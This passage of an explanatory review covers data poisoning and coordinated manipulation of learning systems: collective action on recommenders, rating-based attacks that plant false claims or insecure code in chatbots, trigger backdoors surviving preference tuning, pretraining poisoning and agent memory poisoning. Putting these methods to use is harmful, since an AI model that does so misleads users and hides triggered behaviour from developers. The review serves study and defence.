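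Let *S* be the probability that a randomly chosen person would get the desired label after adding the signal. Let ξ be the fraction of unchanged records that already look like records with the signal. If the classifier is the best possible one for the data the firm sees, then

*S* ≥ 1 − ξ(1 − α)/α.

The best classifier gives each input the label that most often accompanies it in the training data, so it can fail the group on a marked input only where other people's records outnumber the group's. The group's records on all such inputs make up α(1 − *S*) of the data. Other people's records there make up at most (1 − α)ξ, because that is the most their marked records can make up in total. So α(1 − *S*) is at most (1 − α)ξ, and rearranging gives the bound.

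If the signal appears in one in a thousand unchanged records, a group that controls 1 per cent of the data is guaranteed to succeed at least 90 per cent of the time. If it appears in one in a hundred, the guaranteed success rate falls to 1 per cent, and the group would need 9.1 per cent of the data to raise it to 90 per cent. A rare signal helps because few unchanged records contradict the group's records, just as the shop's rival needed fewer false orders in a district with few genuine ones.

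The guarantee is weaker if the classifier is imperfect, and Hardt and colleagues corrected their statement of exactly how much weaker in a 2024 revision. It is also weaker if members cannot choose their labels, because only those whose records already have the desired label then add the signal, which leaves the group with fewer useful records.

Hardt and colleagues tested the theory on almost 30,000 résumés from a platform for freelancers. A language model learned to tag each résumé with skills in information technology. The group needed fewer than a hundred changed résumés for near-perfect success when members could change both the text and the labels, and a few hundred when they could change only the text. The signal's position in the résumé hardly mattered, provided the signal occurred nowhere else in the collection. Better-trained models were easier to steer because they learned the planted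 association more reliably.

The benefit of a favourable label depends on how much it raises members' revenue. The survey *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023) adds a simple model in which the platform promotes whatever the classifier approves, and promotion raises revenue by a fixed amount. Members then gain at least *S* times that amount on average. If promotion hardly affects sales, they gain little even from a classifier they control completely. *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) also raises the problem of free-riding, which it traces back to older research on collective action. A freelancer who hears about the character can add it to a résumé after the model has learned it, without having helped to teach it.

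### Fans who move one song

Baumann and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems*, applied the idea to music. Fans of a little-known artist each add the same new song to one of their playlists. The recommender learns from stored playlists which songs tend to follow which, and suggests songs to continue a playlist. The researchers used a public version of a model that the streaming service Deezer had deployed, and trained it on a million Spotify playlists.

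The fans' influence depended on where they put the song. In the most effective strategy for small groups, each fan places it directly after the least popular song in the playlist. The training data contains few continuations of that song, so a single example can outweigh the rest. A rare signal gives the same advantage in Hardt and colleagues' theory. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner measured amplification, the share of test playlists for which the model recommends the song divided by the share of training playlists that contain it.

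| Playlists the group controls | Amplification, song placed after a rare one | Amplification, random position | Test playlists for which the model recommends the song, rare-song strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 (0.02%) | 22.8 | 0 | 0.46% |
| 1,000 (0.1%) | 16.4 | 3.4 | 1.6% |
| 2,000 (0.2%) | 10.7 | 4.3 | 2.1% |

The first amplification figure had a standard deviation of 6.2 over repeated runs, so the exact values are uncertain, but the difference from random placement is large. The highest amplification was about 25, which was 40 times that of an ordinary song with equally few appearances. The second number is larger because ordinary songs that rare get less than a proportional share of recommendations.

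The fans need to know which songs are rare. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner used public stream counts from 2024 in place of the true song frequencies in playlists made between 2010 and 2017. A group with 1 per cent of the playlists still got over 85 per cent of the amplification it would have had with full information, and a group with 0.1 per cent got about half. Other artists lost little. The promoted song displaced recommendations across all levels of popularity, and even for groups with more than 3 per cent of the playlists, fewer than 15 per cent of the song's recommendations replaced one that the listener had chosen.

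Readers on TikTok have organised in a similar way to support authors whose books they believe the algorithm suppresses. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2025) explains how a recommender can neglect minority tastes without anyone intending it. A model that compresses the table of users and items keeps the strongest patterns and may drop the preferences of a small group. If enough mainstream readers also rate a niche book, the pattern becomes strong enough for the model to keep. But if they rate it too highly, the model will wrongly classify them as niche readers and give them worse recommendations.

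They tested a looser version of this on 85,238 users of the book site Goodreads. A small language model learned to pick two of four new books for each reader. The coordinated group consisted of 80 per cent of the readers who had chosen one of the 30 most popular books. Each member added to their shelf one of ten neglected books and an older book by one of the same authors. Before this, the model recommended the neglected books to between 7 and 58 per cent of the test readers who had chosen them, depending on the author. Afterwards, it recommended them to at least 90 per cent, while its overall accuracy fell by no more than 0.2 per cent.

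Each of these percentages is based on 10 to 26 readers, and no real campaign is likely to recruit four-fifths of the mainstream audience. Fedorova and colleagues expect smaller groups to succeed too, but did not test them because retraining was expensive. The experiment shows that the model can learn minority tastes from other people's gestures, but not how many gestures that takes. Trying to influence other people's recommendations seems to be common. In a survey by the same researchers, 32 of 100 users of recommendation platforms said they had interacted with content, or avoided it, for that purpose.

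### Several groups at once

A popular platform may attract several campaigns that are unaware of each other. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (Karan, Karahalios and colleagues, 2025) simulated two groups of 10, 20 or 50 people on a data set of 100,000 film ratings. Each group picked ten films that its members liked and changed its ratings of them to the highest or lowest score. The groups helped each other when both promoted films or both demoted them. When one promoted and the other demoted, each made the other less effective, even though the researchers had built the groups around users with very different tastes. A group's size mattered more than how similar its members were.

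The researchers also repeated the résumé experiment with two groups that used different characters and wanted different labels. Each group almost always succeeded alone, but when both were active, the success rate could fall to nearly 25 per cent. The software that splits text into units for the language model treated the two characters as identical, so the groups were unknowingly teaching the model contradictory labels for the same signal. The groups did not interfere with each other when they used two other characters that the software treated as different. Members could hardly have foreseen the conflict without access to the model.

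Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives*, extended Hardt and colleagues' bound to this situation. Take one group with a share α of the data. Let *A* be the share of all groups together, and β the share of the other groups that want the same label. Let *q* be the largest fraction of any other group's changed records that carry this group's signal. Finally, let Δ be the largest gap, among unchanged records with the signal, between the frequency of the most common label and that of the desired one. For the best possible classifier, the group's success is at least

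1 − ξΔ(1 − *A*)/α − *q*(*A* − α − β)/α.

The first subtraction is for resistance from people who belong to no group, and the second is for competition between groups. Suppose two groups each hold 1 per cent of the data and want different labels. If a tenth of the second group's records carry the first group's signal, the first group's guarantee falls by 10 percentage points. If both groups use the same signal, as the résumé groups did by accident, it falls by 100 points, which leaves no guarantee.

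This formula does not count allies as competitors, but it gives little weight to their help. The later paper *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2026) includes that help in its analysis. Four equal groups that together hold 4 per cent of the data are as strong as one group holding 4 per cent if they plant the same signal with the same label. If their signals are unrelated, each group has only the strength of its own 1 per cent. If they attach different labels to the same signal, no group has any guarantee of success.

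To check the theory, the researchers let two groups edit 30 per cent of 877,909 US census records and trained two common kinds of classifier. With both classifiers, the groups' success was at least as high as the bound in all 30 cases, although in nine of them the bound was too low to guarantee anything. On artificial data, the groups' success with one of the classifiers fell below the bound in 2 of 30 cases because the classifier was too simple to fit the pattern. Editing 30 per cent of the data is suitable for testing the mathematics, but few campaigns could reach that share. Groups may be able to judge their chances in advance, because *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* (2025) derives guarantees that a group can calculate for itself.

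### Attack or bargaining

NIST's definition of data poisoning fits most of these campaigns if the users count as adversaries. Hardt and colleagues reject that description, calling their approach "decidedly not adversarial". They argue that firms use data to rank and control workers, whose interests differ from the firms', and that a single worker has too little data to influence the model. Coordination then resembles collective bargaining, with data in place of labour. The same argument applies to drivers who coordinate to raise fares and to people who organise app-rating campaigns.

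Karan and colleagues object to the vocabulary of security research because calling one side attackers and the other defenders presupposes that the system is good for everyone and worth defending, although it may be biased or serve its users badly. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner found that 80 per cent of a music recommendation model's recommendations went to 10 per cent of artists. A platform that treats such a distribution as correct will regard any attempt to change it as damage.

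One objection to this view is that the mathematics is the same whoever uses it. Hardt and colleagues acknowledge that their work is technically close to research on poisoning and on backdoors (hidden signals that trigger a chosen output). Under their most effective strategy, members also submit labels that may be false. False skill tags would mislead employers who rely on them, whatever the applicant's grievance against the platform, and would disadvantage applicants who had never heard of the signal.

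One proposed way to distinguish between campaigns is by whether their participants are real people. Shilling attacks use fake accounts, whereas the fans Baumann and Mendler-Dünner describe are real listeners who add a single song to each playlist and continue to use it. Authenticity is a clearer test than motive, since a platform can sometimes establish that an account is fake but can rarely tell why a real person added a song. But it does not separate harmless campaigns from harmful ones. Real users can organise to make an artist's work less likely to be recommended, and Baumann and Mendler-Dünner warn that popular artists, or individuals who control many playlists, could use the strategy to increase their advantage.

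Who loses from a campaign also matters. Fedorova and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, a successful campaign improves some readers' recommendations and makes nobody's worse. The platform also benefits if it values accurate recommendations. If it values engagement, it benefits almost by definition, because members interact with more books than they otherwise would. In the music experiment, by contrast, every place the new song gained was lost by another song, even if the losses were spread across many songs. Whether that is unfair depends on whether the earlier distribution was fair, which can't be determined by measuring the recommender.

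### What listeners would do next

These recommender experiments train models on edited records and count the resulting recommendations, but no real users receive them. In the playlist study, a recommendation counts as relevant if the song appears in the part of the playlist that the researchers hid from the model. The promoted song was new and could not appear there, so the test could not show whether listeners would have liked it. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner calculated the effect on accuracy once with the song always counted as irrelevant and once with it always counted as relevant. They left the long-term dynamics to future research.

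Those dynamics could matter more than the first effect. On a service with a million playlists, 200 fans would get the song recommended for about 4,560 playlists at the rate in the table. If one in twenty of those listeners added it, the next training set would contain 228 new examples, more than the fans had supplied, and the song might continue to spread without them. If listeners skipped it and the service learned from skips, the recommendations could disappear at the next retraining. If the song did spread, the data would look the same as for a song that became popular on its merits. Once the first few listeners had freely chosen to keep it, the two cases would be hard to distinguish even in principle.

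## Experiments on language models trained on user ratings

Chatbot developers can use their users' ratings to train their models. Each thumbs-up or thumbs-down leaves a record of the user's request, the model's answer and the rating. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use such ratings to train a reward model, which predicts how much people will like an answer, and then train the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the chatbot on pairs of answers in which people preferred one to the other. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) uses single answers marked good or bad, so it can use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as they are.

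*LLM Hypnosis* (Hilel, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) gives three reasons why developers considered it safe to train on ordinary users' ratings. Developers pool many people's ratings, so one person's should have little effect. Preference tuning seemed to change only a model's tone, style and readiness to refuse requests, not its factual knowledge. Users can rate only what the model has written, so they cannot add their own text to the answers it learns from.

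Earlier attacks on preference tuning mostly assumed that the attacker controlled both the answers in the training data and their ratings. In 2023, for example, Rando and Tramèr poisoned the comparisons from which a reward model learns, so that a secret phrase would make the chatbot comply with harmful requests. In 2024, Baumgärtner and colleagues, and separately Fu and colleagues, made models speak more favourably of chosen subjects by adding a small number of comparisons. According to Hilel and colleagues, some earlier work used ratings alone, but it changed only simple features of style.

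### Rewarding one of two answers

In the attack studied by Hilel and colleagues, the attacker has an ordinary account and can only send requests and rate answers. The attacker wants the model to give other people a false answer to some question. To do this, the attacker asks the model to choose at random between a harmless statement and the false one, and rates the answer as good when the false one appears. The attacker can also rate the harmless one as bad. The model wrote the false statement itself, and the record looks like any other rated answer.

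This works best when the model is unsure which statement to give. Suppose it gives the false one with probability *p*. The attacker can reward that answer only when it appears, which happens in a fraction *p* of attempts. In a simple model of a choice between two answers, each reward then strengthens the leaning towards the false one in proportion to 1 − *p*, because an answer that is already almost certain has little room to become more likely. The average effect per attempt is therefore proportional to

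*p*(1 − *p*).

The value of *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.25 when the odds are even and 0.0475 when *p* is 5 or 95 per cent, so an attempt at even odds teaches the model about five times as much. The attacker also needs what the model learns from their unusual request to affect its answers to other people's questions. Hilel and colleagues therefore tested a version in which the attacker's request also contained the ordinary question.

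The main experiments used Zephyr, an open model with 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The researchers trained it with KTO on 2,000 rated answers, 200 of them the attacker's and the rest from a public collection. One false claim concerned an invented animal called a wag. They then counted how often the trained model gave the false statement in a pair a higher probability than the harmless one.

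Before the attack, the model preferred the false statement in 5 per cent of cases. Afterwards it did so in 51 per cent, or 65 per cent if the attacker's requests had included the ordinary question. When the researchers wrote the false answers into the training data themselves, the figure was 97 per cent. Users could not write the answers, which weakened the attack considerably but did not stop it. The model's score on a test of general knowledge hardly changed, so a developer who checked only general ability before release would probably not have noticed the attack.

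Hilel and colleagues also tested the attack with four false news stories, such as a one-day fall of 9 per cent in American share prices. The model's preference for the false story rose from 34 to 80.7 per cent. The starting figure is high because a model this small often gets such questions wrong. With 250 to 1,000 false ratings, the preference typically reached 75 to 87 per cent. When the researchers mixed 1,000 false ratings with ordinary ones, it was 85 per cent with 2,000 ordinary ratings and still 73 per cent with 10,000.

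In a further test, the attacker rewarded code that contacts a cryptocurrency exchange without checking the server's identity, which would let an eavesdropper intercept the data. After training on 5,000 rated answers, of which 40 per cent came from the attacker, the model preferred the insecure version in 53 per cent of cases, up from at most 3 per cent.

The ordinary ratings in these experiments did little to counteract the attack. They came from a collection on which Zephyr's developers had already trained it, which the researchers chose because they expected it to hardly change the model. None of the collection was about wags, so the attacker supplied every rating on that subject. The result for 10,000 ordinary ratings therefore shows that unrelated ratings do little to dilute an attack, but not what would happen if thousands of real users were rating answers about the same company or news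 as the attacker at the same time.

### Choosing a false claim and stating it

A model that prefers a false statement when shown two options may still not produce that statement when asked a question. Hilel and colleagues tested this with free-form answers in a revised version of their paper. Even when the attacker supplied 5,000 of 10,000 ratings, invented facts appeared in only 16 per cent of answers. Insecure code appeared in 60 per cent of answers.

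Part of the gap comes from how the researchers measured success. In at least some of the two-statement tests, the false statement came from a list also used in training, so the model could do well by recognising a familiar sentence. For free-form answers about facts, another language model, GPT-4o, scored how closely each answer repeated the planted claim and whether it showed subtler signs of influence. Repeating the claim counted for 70 per cent of the score, and an answer needed at least 0.4 out of 1 to count as poisoned. Answers that showed only subtle influence could score at most 0.3, so the 16 per cent excludes them. The researchers also trained the model differently, using a fifth of the learning rate and three passes through the data instead of one, because its answers might otherwise have broken down.

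The rest of the gap may come from what preference tuning rewards. For an answer with the rating *f*, which is +1 or −1, KTO tries to minimise

1 − σ(*f*β(*r* − *z*)).

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, *z* measures how far the model as a whole has moved from its starting point, and β sets how strongly training keeps it near that point. The term *r* is the logarithm of the answer's probability under the new model divided by its probability under the old one. Doubling an answer's probability therefore changes *r* by the same amount whether it rises from 30 to 60 per cent or from one in a million to two in a million. The false statement starts near 50 per cent when the attacker offers two statements, but it starts out extremely unlikely when someone just asks what a wag is, and there it can become many times more likely without ever appearing.

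This would also explain why insecure code spreads more easily than invented facts. A model that writes a program to contact a server can already write code that switches off the identity check, so the attacker only needs to change one small choice. To describe the wag as a jungle animal, the model has to make a claim that it would never have made before. Hilel and colleagues did not test this explanation, and they tried only one kind of insecure code.

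They also repeated some of the experiments using DPO, with the same model, data and tests. They call the results comparable, but the two success rates they report are only 11 and 5 per cent. Either DPO is much harder to attack this way or the attack needs redesigning for it.

Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, independently found a similar gap. They poisoned a tenth of the preference pairs in a public data set so that a model trained with DPO would criticise AI whenever the subject came up. Their attacker wrote both answers in each poisoned pair, which a chatbot user cannot do. After training, two models gave the critical answer a higher probability than the neutral one in 98.7 and 99.6 per cent of the poisoned pairs. But when the models freely answered new questions about AI, only 30 and 7 per cent of their answers were critical, compared with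 1 per cent before training. Wu and colleagues suggest that this gap arises because DPO only has to make the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one, which it can do without making the preferred answer likely. Both models also scored higher on the data set's measure of helpfulness, one of them by 18 percentage points, so a developer might have welcomed the poisoned data.

Poisoning can also be effective with DPO, however. *DPOison-VL* (2026) reports an attack on a 2-billion-parameter model that answers questions about images. With 8 per cent of the preference data poisoned, the attack remained effective through five passes of DPO training. The researchers evaluated it on free-form answers, using an automatic judge whose verdicts largely matched their own reading of the answers.

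Nobody seems to have published a direct replication of Hilel and colleagues' attack yet. In the 2026 experiments on preference data, the attacker always has more control than a thumbs-up button provides, so their successes do not confirm the original result. Wu and colleagues' weak result is more informative, because an attacker limited to ratings would presumably do no better under the same conditions.

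### When the model goes through several stages

Developers usually train a chatbot in stages, first on example answers and then on preferences. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined what happens to poisoning from one stage during the next. They used four models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. The attacker wanted each model to comply with harmful requests that contained a particular phrase, known as a trigger, and to refuse those that did not.

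Poisoning about 90 of the 4,500 examples that teach a model to refuse (2 per cent) was enough to make the trigger work more than 90 per cent of the time after the first stage of training. Preference tuning on clean data, with either DPO or RLHF, then reduced that rate to almost zero, so a developer who tested only the finished model would have concluded that the attack had failed.

The effect returned when the attacker poisoned just 0.5 per cent of the refusal examples, about 22 of them, and then up to 1 per cent of the preference pairs. After DPO, the trigger worked nearly every time. In RLHF, poisoning 5 per cent of the reward model's data had no meaningful effect by itself, but it revived a trigger that the attacker had planted in the first stage. Sanderson and colleagues conclude that testing each stage separately underestimates the danger.

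Hilel and colleagues tested their model straight after the poisoned tuning, and these results suggest that later rounds of clean training might have removed much of what it had learned. They also suggest that a false claim that seems to have disappeared could return after a few more false ratings in a later round. Nobody appears to have tested this for claims that carry no trigger.

The experiments differ so much in what the attacker controls that their percentages are easy to misread.

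| Experiment | What the attacker controls | Attacker's share | Success in free-form answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hilel and colleagues, KTO | Requests and ratings | 50% of ratings | 16% for invented facts |
| Wu and colleagues, DPO | Both answers in a pair and the verdict | 10% of pairs | 30% and 7% on questions about AI |
| Sanderson and colleagues, DPO | The trigger and the verdict | 2% of pairs | 100% for one small model, if the trigger is present |
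| Sanderson and colleagues, RLHF | The trigger and the verdict | 5% of pairs | Hardly any |

The last two rows describe attacks on the preference data alone. They suggest that it matters whether ratings train the chatbot directly or only a reward model. A reward model learns from the false verdicts, but it can reinforce the unwanted answers only if the chatbot produces them itself. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) notes that a verdict influences the trained model less directly and less predictably than a numerical reward would. It cites theoretical work by Nika and colleagues (2025), which found that an attacker may need a large poisoned data set to mislead such training. Bose and colleagues' certificates, which limit the harm an attacker can do, cover only a very simple reward model, so they do not settle the question for chatbots.

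### Why the number of documents can matter more than their share

Much larger experiments on pretraining, an earlier stage of training, suggest that attackers need very little data to manipulate a language model. In pretraining, developers train a model on an enormous collection of text, mostly from the public web, before any preference tuning. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents to the training data in which meaningless text followed a trigger, so that the finished model would produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

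The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, although the largest models had been trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the training text for the smallest standard model and 0.00016 per cent for the largest. Souly and colleagues conclude that attacks do not get harder as models and data sets grow. If anything, they get easier, because a larger data set gives an attacker more places to add documents.

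They found the same pattern when they fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model to refuse harmful requests except after a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the number of poisoned examples they needed. Hilel and colleagues' results were roughly similar, since five times as many ordinary ratings only moderately weakened the effect of the same 1,000 false ones.

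In the shop, by contrast, the number of false orders the rival needed grew in proportion to the number of genuine ones. The two results are compatible because the number of false records needed depends on how much honest data contradicts them. The shop's genuine orders were of the same type as the rival's, so each one pulled the estimate back. A well-chosen trigger appears in almost no clean documents, so adding a billion more would not contradict it. Under Hardt and colleagues' bound for coordinated users, a group likewise needs fewer records when its signal is rare in the rest of the data.

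Ratings meant to change the answers to ordinary questions lack this advantage. The false news in Hilel and colleagues' experiments had to affect anyone who asked about a well-known company or index, without a trigger. On a busy service, many other people would rate answers about the same subjects, so the number of false ratings would probably have to grow with the number of genuine ones, as it did for the shop. The attacker would have the best chance with subjects that few people ask about, but the false answers would then reach fewer people.

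An attacker who poisons pretraining data writes whole documents, and the model learns to reproduce text like theirs word for word, whereas a rating only makes an answer more or less likely. Methods such as KTO are also designed to keep the model close to its starting point. Producing gibberish after a trigger is a simple behaviour, and Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complicated behaviour takes more examples.

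Souly and colleagues also did not test whether their pretraining attacks survive the later stages that turn a model into a chatbot, and continued training on clean text gradually weakened one of the attacks. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) followed poisoned models through those stages, in single runs. When 0.1 per cent of the pretraining data was poisoned, the trigger still worked at least once in 32 attempts on 20 per cent of prompts after the final stage. At rates of 0.01 per cent and below, it did so on at most 1.4 per cent of prompts. The two studies do not contradict each other, because the behaviour in the later one differed from the gibberish in Souly and colleagues' experiments, but the later study shows that a tiny number of documents is not enough for every purpose.

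### From the laboratory to a commercial chatbot

Hilel and colleagues did not attack a commercial chatbot. They created the false ratings with a script instead of collecting them through a chat window, and acknowledge that companies may already filter out such ratings. They informed the major providers before publishing. Companies rarely describe how they use ratings, but OpenAI's 2025 update of GPT-4o showed that user feedback can change a widely used model in ways its developers did not intend.

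*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes in unusual detail how Meta improved the model behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger over 15 versions. Meta trains its main reward model on paid annotators' comparisons of answers, and a separate, smaller model on users' thumbs-up reactions. The smaller model predicts whether an answer will get a thumbs-up. The developers considered it too easy to exploit to use directly in reinforcement learning, so they use it only to help rank candidate answers that their language models have generated for real users' prompts. The best answers then become training examples.

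A false thumbs-up in this system therefore teaches the smaller model something about which answers people like, and that model has only a secondary effect on the ranking. The chatbot does not learn the rated answer itself. If somebody else asks what a wag is, the candidates are unlikely to include the jungle animal, so the ranking cannot promote it. Insecure code would be more likely to be promoted, because some candidates might contain it anyway.

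An attacker's own requests could bring the false claim into the training data. Each request contains the claim, so if the developers generate candidate responses to it, about half will repeat the claim, and one that ranked high enough would be used for training. Meta's selection rule makes this harder. It groups prompts by meaning, removes those that are too similar to one another, and allows no character to supply more than 3 per cent of the conversations. This would probably reduce hundreds of nearly identical requests to a handful. The developers introduced these steps to keep the data varied, and Nie and colleagues do not report testing them against an attacker who rewords each request.

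## Deliberate manipulation observed in deployed systems

People have tried to manipulate deployed learning systems with false reports, ratings and messages, but it is rarely clear what their attempts changed. A false rating changes an average immediately, without any retraining, so a change in the average does not show that a trained model has changed. To show that, investigators would have to compare the versions before and after retraining, using cases that the manipulators had not touched. Usually only the company that runs the system can do this, and no company seems to have published such a comparison for any of the best-known attempts.

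### False reports to Gmail and the app stores

A Gmail user who finds a legitimate message in the spam folder can mark it "not spam", which gives Google a label. Bursztein, who worked on Google's defences against abuse, wrote that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly tried to exploit this by marking large amounts of spam as "not spam". This was the most common kind of poisoning attack that Bursztein's team observed. Google saw at least four large campaigns of this kind between the end of November 2017 and early 2018.

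An example based on SpamBayes's method of scoring words illustrates what the spammers hoped to achieve. Suppose a word occurs in 200 of 5,000 spam messages and in none of 5,000 legitimate ones, giving it a score close to 1. If spammers get 101 more messages containing the word into the training set as legitimate mail, its score falls to 0.67. The word still counts as evidence of spam, but much less strongly, so every later message that contains it is more likely to get past the filter.

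Gmail combines several classifiers with a system that tracks senders' reputations, so a change in one component need not change how a message is classified. Bursztein calls the four campaigns attempts and does not say whether they changed the filter's behaviour. They are good evidence that organised groups supply false labels to a deployed learning system, but not that the groups succeeded in manipulating it. They may also be unrepresentative, because if a campaign is large enough for Google to count, Google also has a chance to discount its labels before retraining. A smaller campaign might have worked without being counted.

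In 2017, users of the message board 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings for CNN's app in the Google and Apple app stores, intending to lower its ranking. The ratings could do this without any machine learning, by lowering the app's average. For example, adding 5,000 one-star ratings to 50,000 ratings that average 4.0 lowers the average to 3.7. Deleting them immediately restores the average to 4.0, but would not immediately undo their effect on a trained model. The stores may have used learned models to rank apps, but the campaign counts as manipulation of a score because Bursztein's account does not cover how they calculated the rankings or how far CNN's app fell.

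Bursztein also shows a post from a black-market forum, resembling an advertisement, about how to "use Google" to eliminate a competitor. The post suggests that people saw commercial value in false feedback, but it does not prove that anyone carried out the plan or that it worked.

### Tay

In March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot designed to improve its language through conversation. Users sent it large numbers of malicious messages, and within 16 hours so many of its posts were offensive that Microsoft took it offline. Paleyes and colleagues treat this as an example of data poisoning through a feedback loop.

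Some of what Tay posted required no learning. Users discovered that they could tell the bot to repeat after them, and it would publish their words under its own name. A program with fixed parameters can do that. Screenshots of these posts spread widely, so it is hard to judge from press coverage how much of the offensive material was repetition.

Tay also posted offensive answers to apparently innocent questions, which repetition on request can't explain. These answers might have come from parameters that Microsoft's software had adjusted during the day. But Tay might instead have stored users' phrases and reused them, as an ordinary program could, or picked up the language from the public data Microsoft used to build it. Microsoft said that a coordinated attack had exploited a vulnerability, but didn't describe the vulnerability. Users certainly manipulated Tay's output, but how far they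 changed a trained model is unknown.

### Malware samples that would not run

Security companies exchange suspicious files through VirusTotal, a website that checks each upload with many antivirus programs. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, describes a case involving files uploaded there. Researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual increase in samples of one family of ransomware, malware that locks people's files and demands payment. Many of the samples had arrived within a short time. Their code was between 74 and 98 per cent the same, and all had the same compile time, which is when source code is turned into an executable file.

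The researchers concluded that somebody had taken one real sample and produced variants of it with metame, a tool that rewrites a program's code. According to AVID (2023), a public database of AI vulnerabilities that reproduces the case, the variants did not always run but were still classified as the same ransomware family. If security companies train models on such files, the models may learn to recognise the family by features of the broken variants.

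It is less clear whether any model did learn this. One version of the case description, *added VirusTotal case-study*, describes the samples as having poisoned the data set from which the models learn, but a company could still have removed the files before training. The verdicts on the variants do not show that a model learned from them either, because a model that had never trained on them could have recognised code that was at least 74 per cent the same. The verdicts may not even have been wrong, since a broken copy of a ransomware program arguably belongs to the same family.

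Stronger evidence would be a change in how the companies' products treated other files, for example if they began to block harmless programs after the uploads. The public descriptions include no such change. They also do not identify the uploader or a motive, so the uploads could have been an attack, a test or an experiment.

### Incidents of 2025 and 2026

Recent security incidents often involve AI agents, which are systems that use a language model to carry out multi-step tasks. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian et al., 2026) collects the views of 23 experts on how to report such incidents. Attackers can hide instructions in a document or web page that an agent will read. They can also get false information into the notes an agent keeps between tasks, which security researchers call memory poisoning. Memory poisoning changes stored text, not the model's parameters, so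 an operator who finds the false note can delete it, and an agent that uses the same model with different notes is unaffected.

Pustozerova and colleagues name vulnerabilities from 2025 and 2026, including flaws in Microsoft's Copilot products. These vulnerabilities concern the data, context and tools available to an agent, and none involves retraining on user data. An injected instruction could become training data if the operator later trained a model on the agent's conversations.

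The security company Trend Micro added a poisoning case to ATLAS in 2025. It describes the case as based on a real attack against a model hosted in a software container (a package that holds a program and everything it needs to run). Its researchers had found that 1,453 AI models in container registries, the online stores for such packages, had exploitable vulnerabilities. Altering a model or its data there requires access to the infrastructure, whereas the shop's rival needs only a customer account. The case therefore supports concern about data poisoning in general, but it is not evidence of manipulation through ordinary use.

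### Drivers who log off together

Drivers for ride-hailing companies can manipulate prices even if the pricing system does not learn. Companies such as Uber add a surge fee to the fare when too few drivers are available for the number of passengers. ABC News reported in 2019 that drivers at Reagan National Airport, near Washington, switched off their apps together for a minute or two, several times a night. The system registered a shortage and raised the fare. The drivers then switched the apps back on and accepted trips at the higher price.

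Schröder, Storch and colleagues (2020), in *Anomalous supply shortages from dynamic pricing in on-demand mobility*, use a game between two drivers to explain when this pays. On average there are *D* passengers, a number between 1 and 2. With *S* drivers online and fewer drivers than passengers, the fare is

base fare + maximum surge fee × (*D* − *S*)/*D*.

If only one driver logs off, the driver who stays online is certain to get a passenger at the higher fare, and the one who logged off returns to whatever demand is left. If both log off, the fare rises to its maximum and they share the passengers equally when they return. With a base fare of $10 and a maximum surge fee of $5, the drivers' expected earnings are as follows.

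| | 1.2 passengers on average | 1.8 passengers on average |
|---|---|---|
| Both stay online | $6.00 each | $9.00 each |
| One logs off | $2.17 for that driver, $10.83 for the other | $9.78 for that driver, $12.22 for the other |
| Both log off | $9.00 each | $13.50 each |

With 1.8 passengers, each driver earns more by logging off, whatever the other does. With 1.2, each earns more by staying online, although both would earn more if they both logged off. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so the drivers need some way to hold each other to the plan. They also gain less from logging off if higher fares drive passengers away. The formula uses only the current numbers of drivers and passengers, so the manipulation raises the fare without changing the rule, and the fare returns to $10 once everyone is back online.

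To look for the same behaviour elsewhere, Schröder and colleagues recorded about 28 million Uber price estimates for 137 routes in 59 urban areas between 31 May and 25 June 2019. They separated slow price changes, which follow traffic, from fast ones caused by surge fees. At Reagan National Airport, surge fees rose and fell repeatedly in the evening, with no apparent relation to the passenger capacity of arriving aircraft. Six other locations had a similar pattern, two in New York and one each in Warsaw, Montreal, Chicago and Chennai.

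The researchers had data on prices but not on drivers. They acknowledge that the data do not directly imply that drivers caused the surges at the other six places, though they consider it likely. One reason for caution is that switching between just two prices, one high and one low, can make the supply of drivers swing back and forth without any strategy on their part, as Freund and van Ryzin showed in 2021. Even for Reagan National Airport, the strongest evidence of intent comes from what reporters learned about the drivers, not from the price data.

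Drivers have also used online forums to urge colleagues to stay offline until the price surges. *Price Cycles in Ridesharing Platforms* (Yu, Ma and Wierman, 2022) quotes such posts from London in 2015 and Los Angeles in 2016. The posts show that drivers in both cities knew of the method, but not how many used it.

Yu and colleagues also examined whether drivers benefit. In their model, drivers and passengers arrive at a steady rate, and the platform can change its price only gradually. Drivers go offline when the price falls below one level and return when it reaches another. This can be an equilibrium, in which no driver gains by being the only one to act differently. But where drivers and passengers are sufficiently dense, the drivers as a group earn less than they would without the price cycles. Some get a better fare, but many others get a worse one as the price falls again, and drivers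 lose time waiting. Passengers who get a ride may pay less on average. A minimum price can stop the cycles by removing the low fares that make logging off worthwhile.

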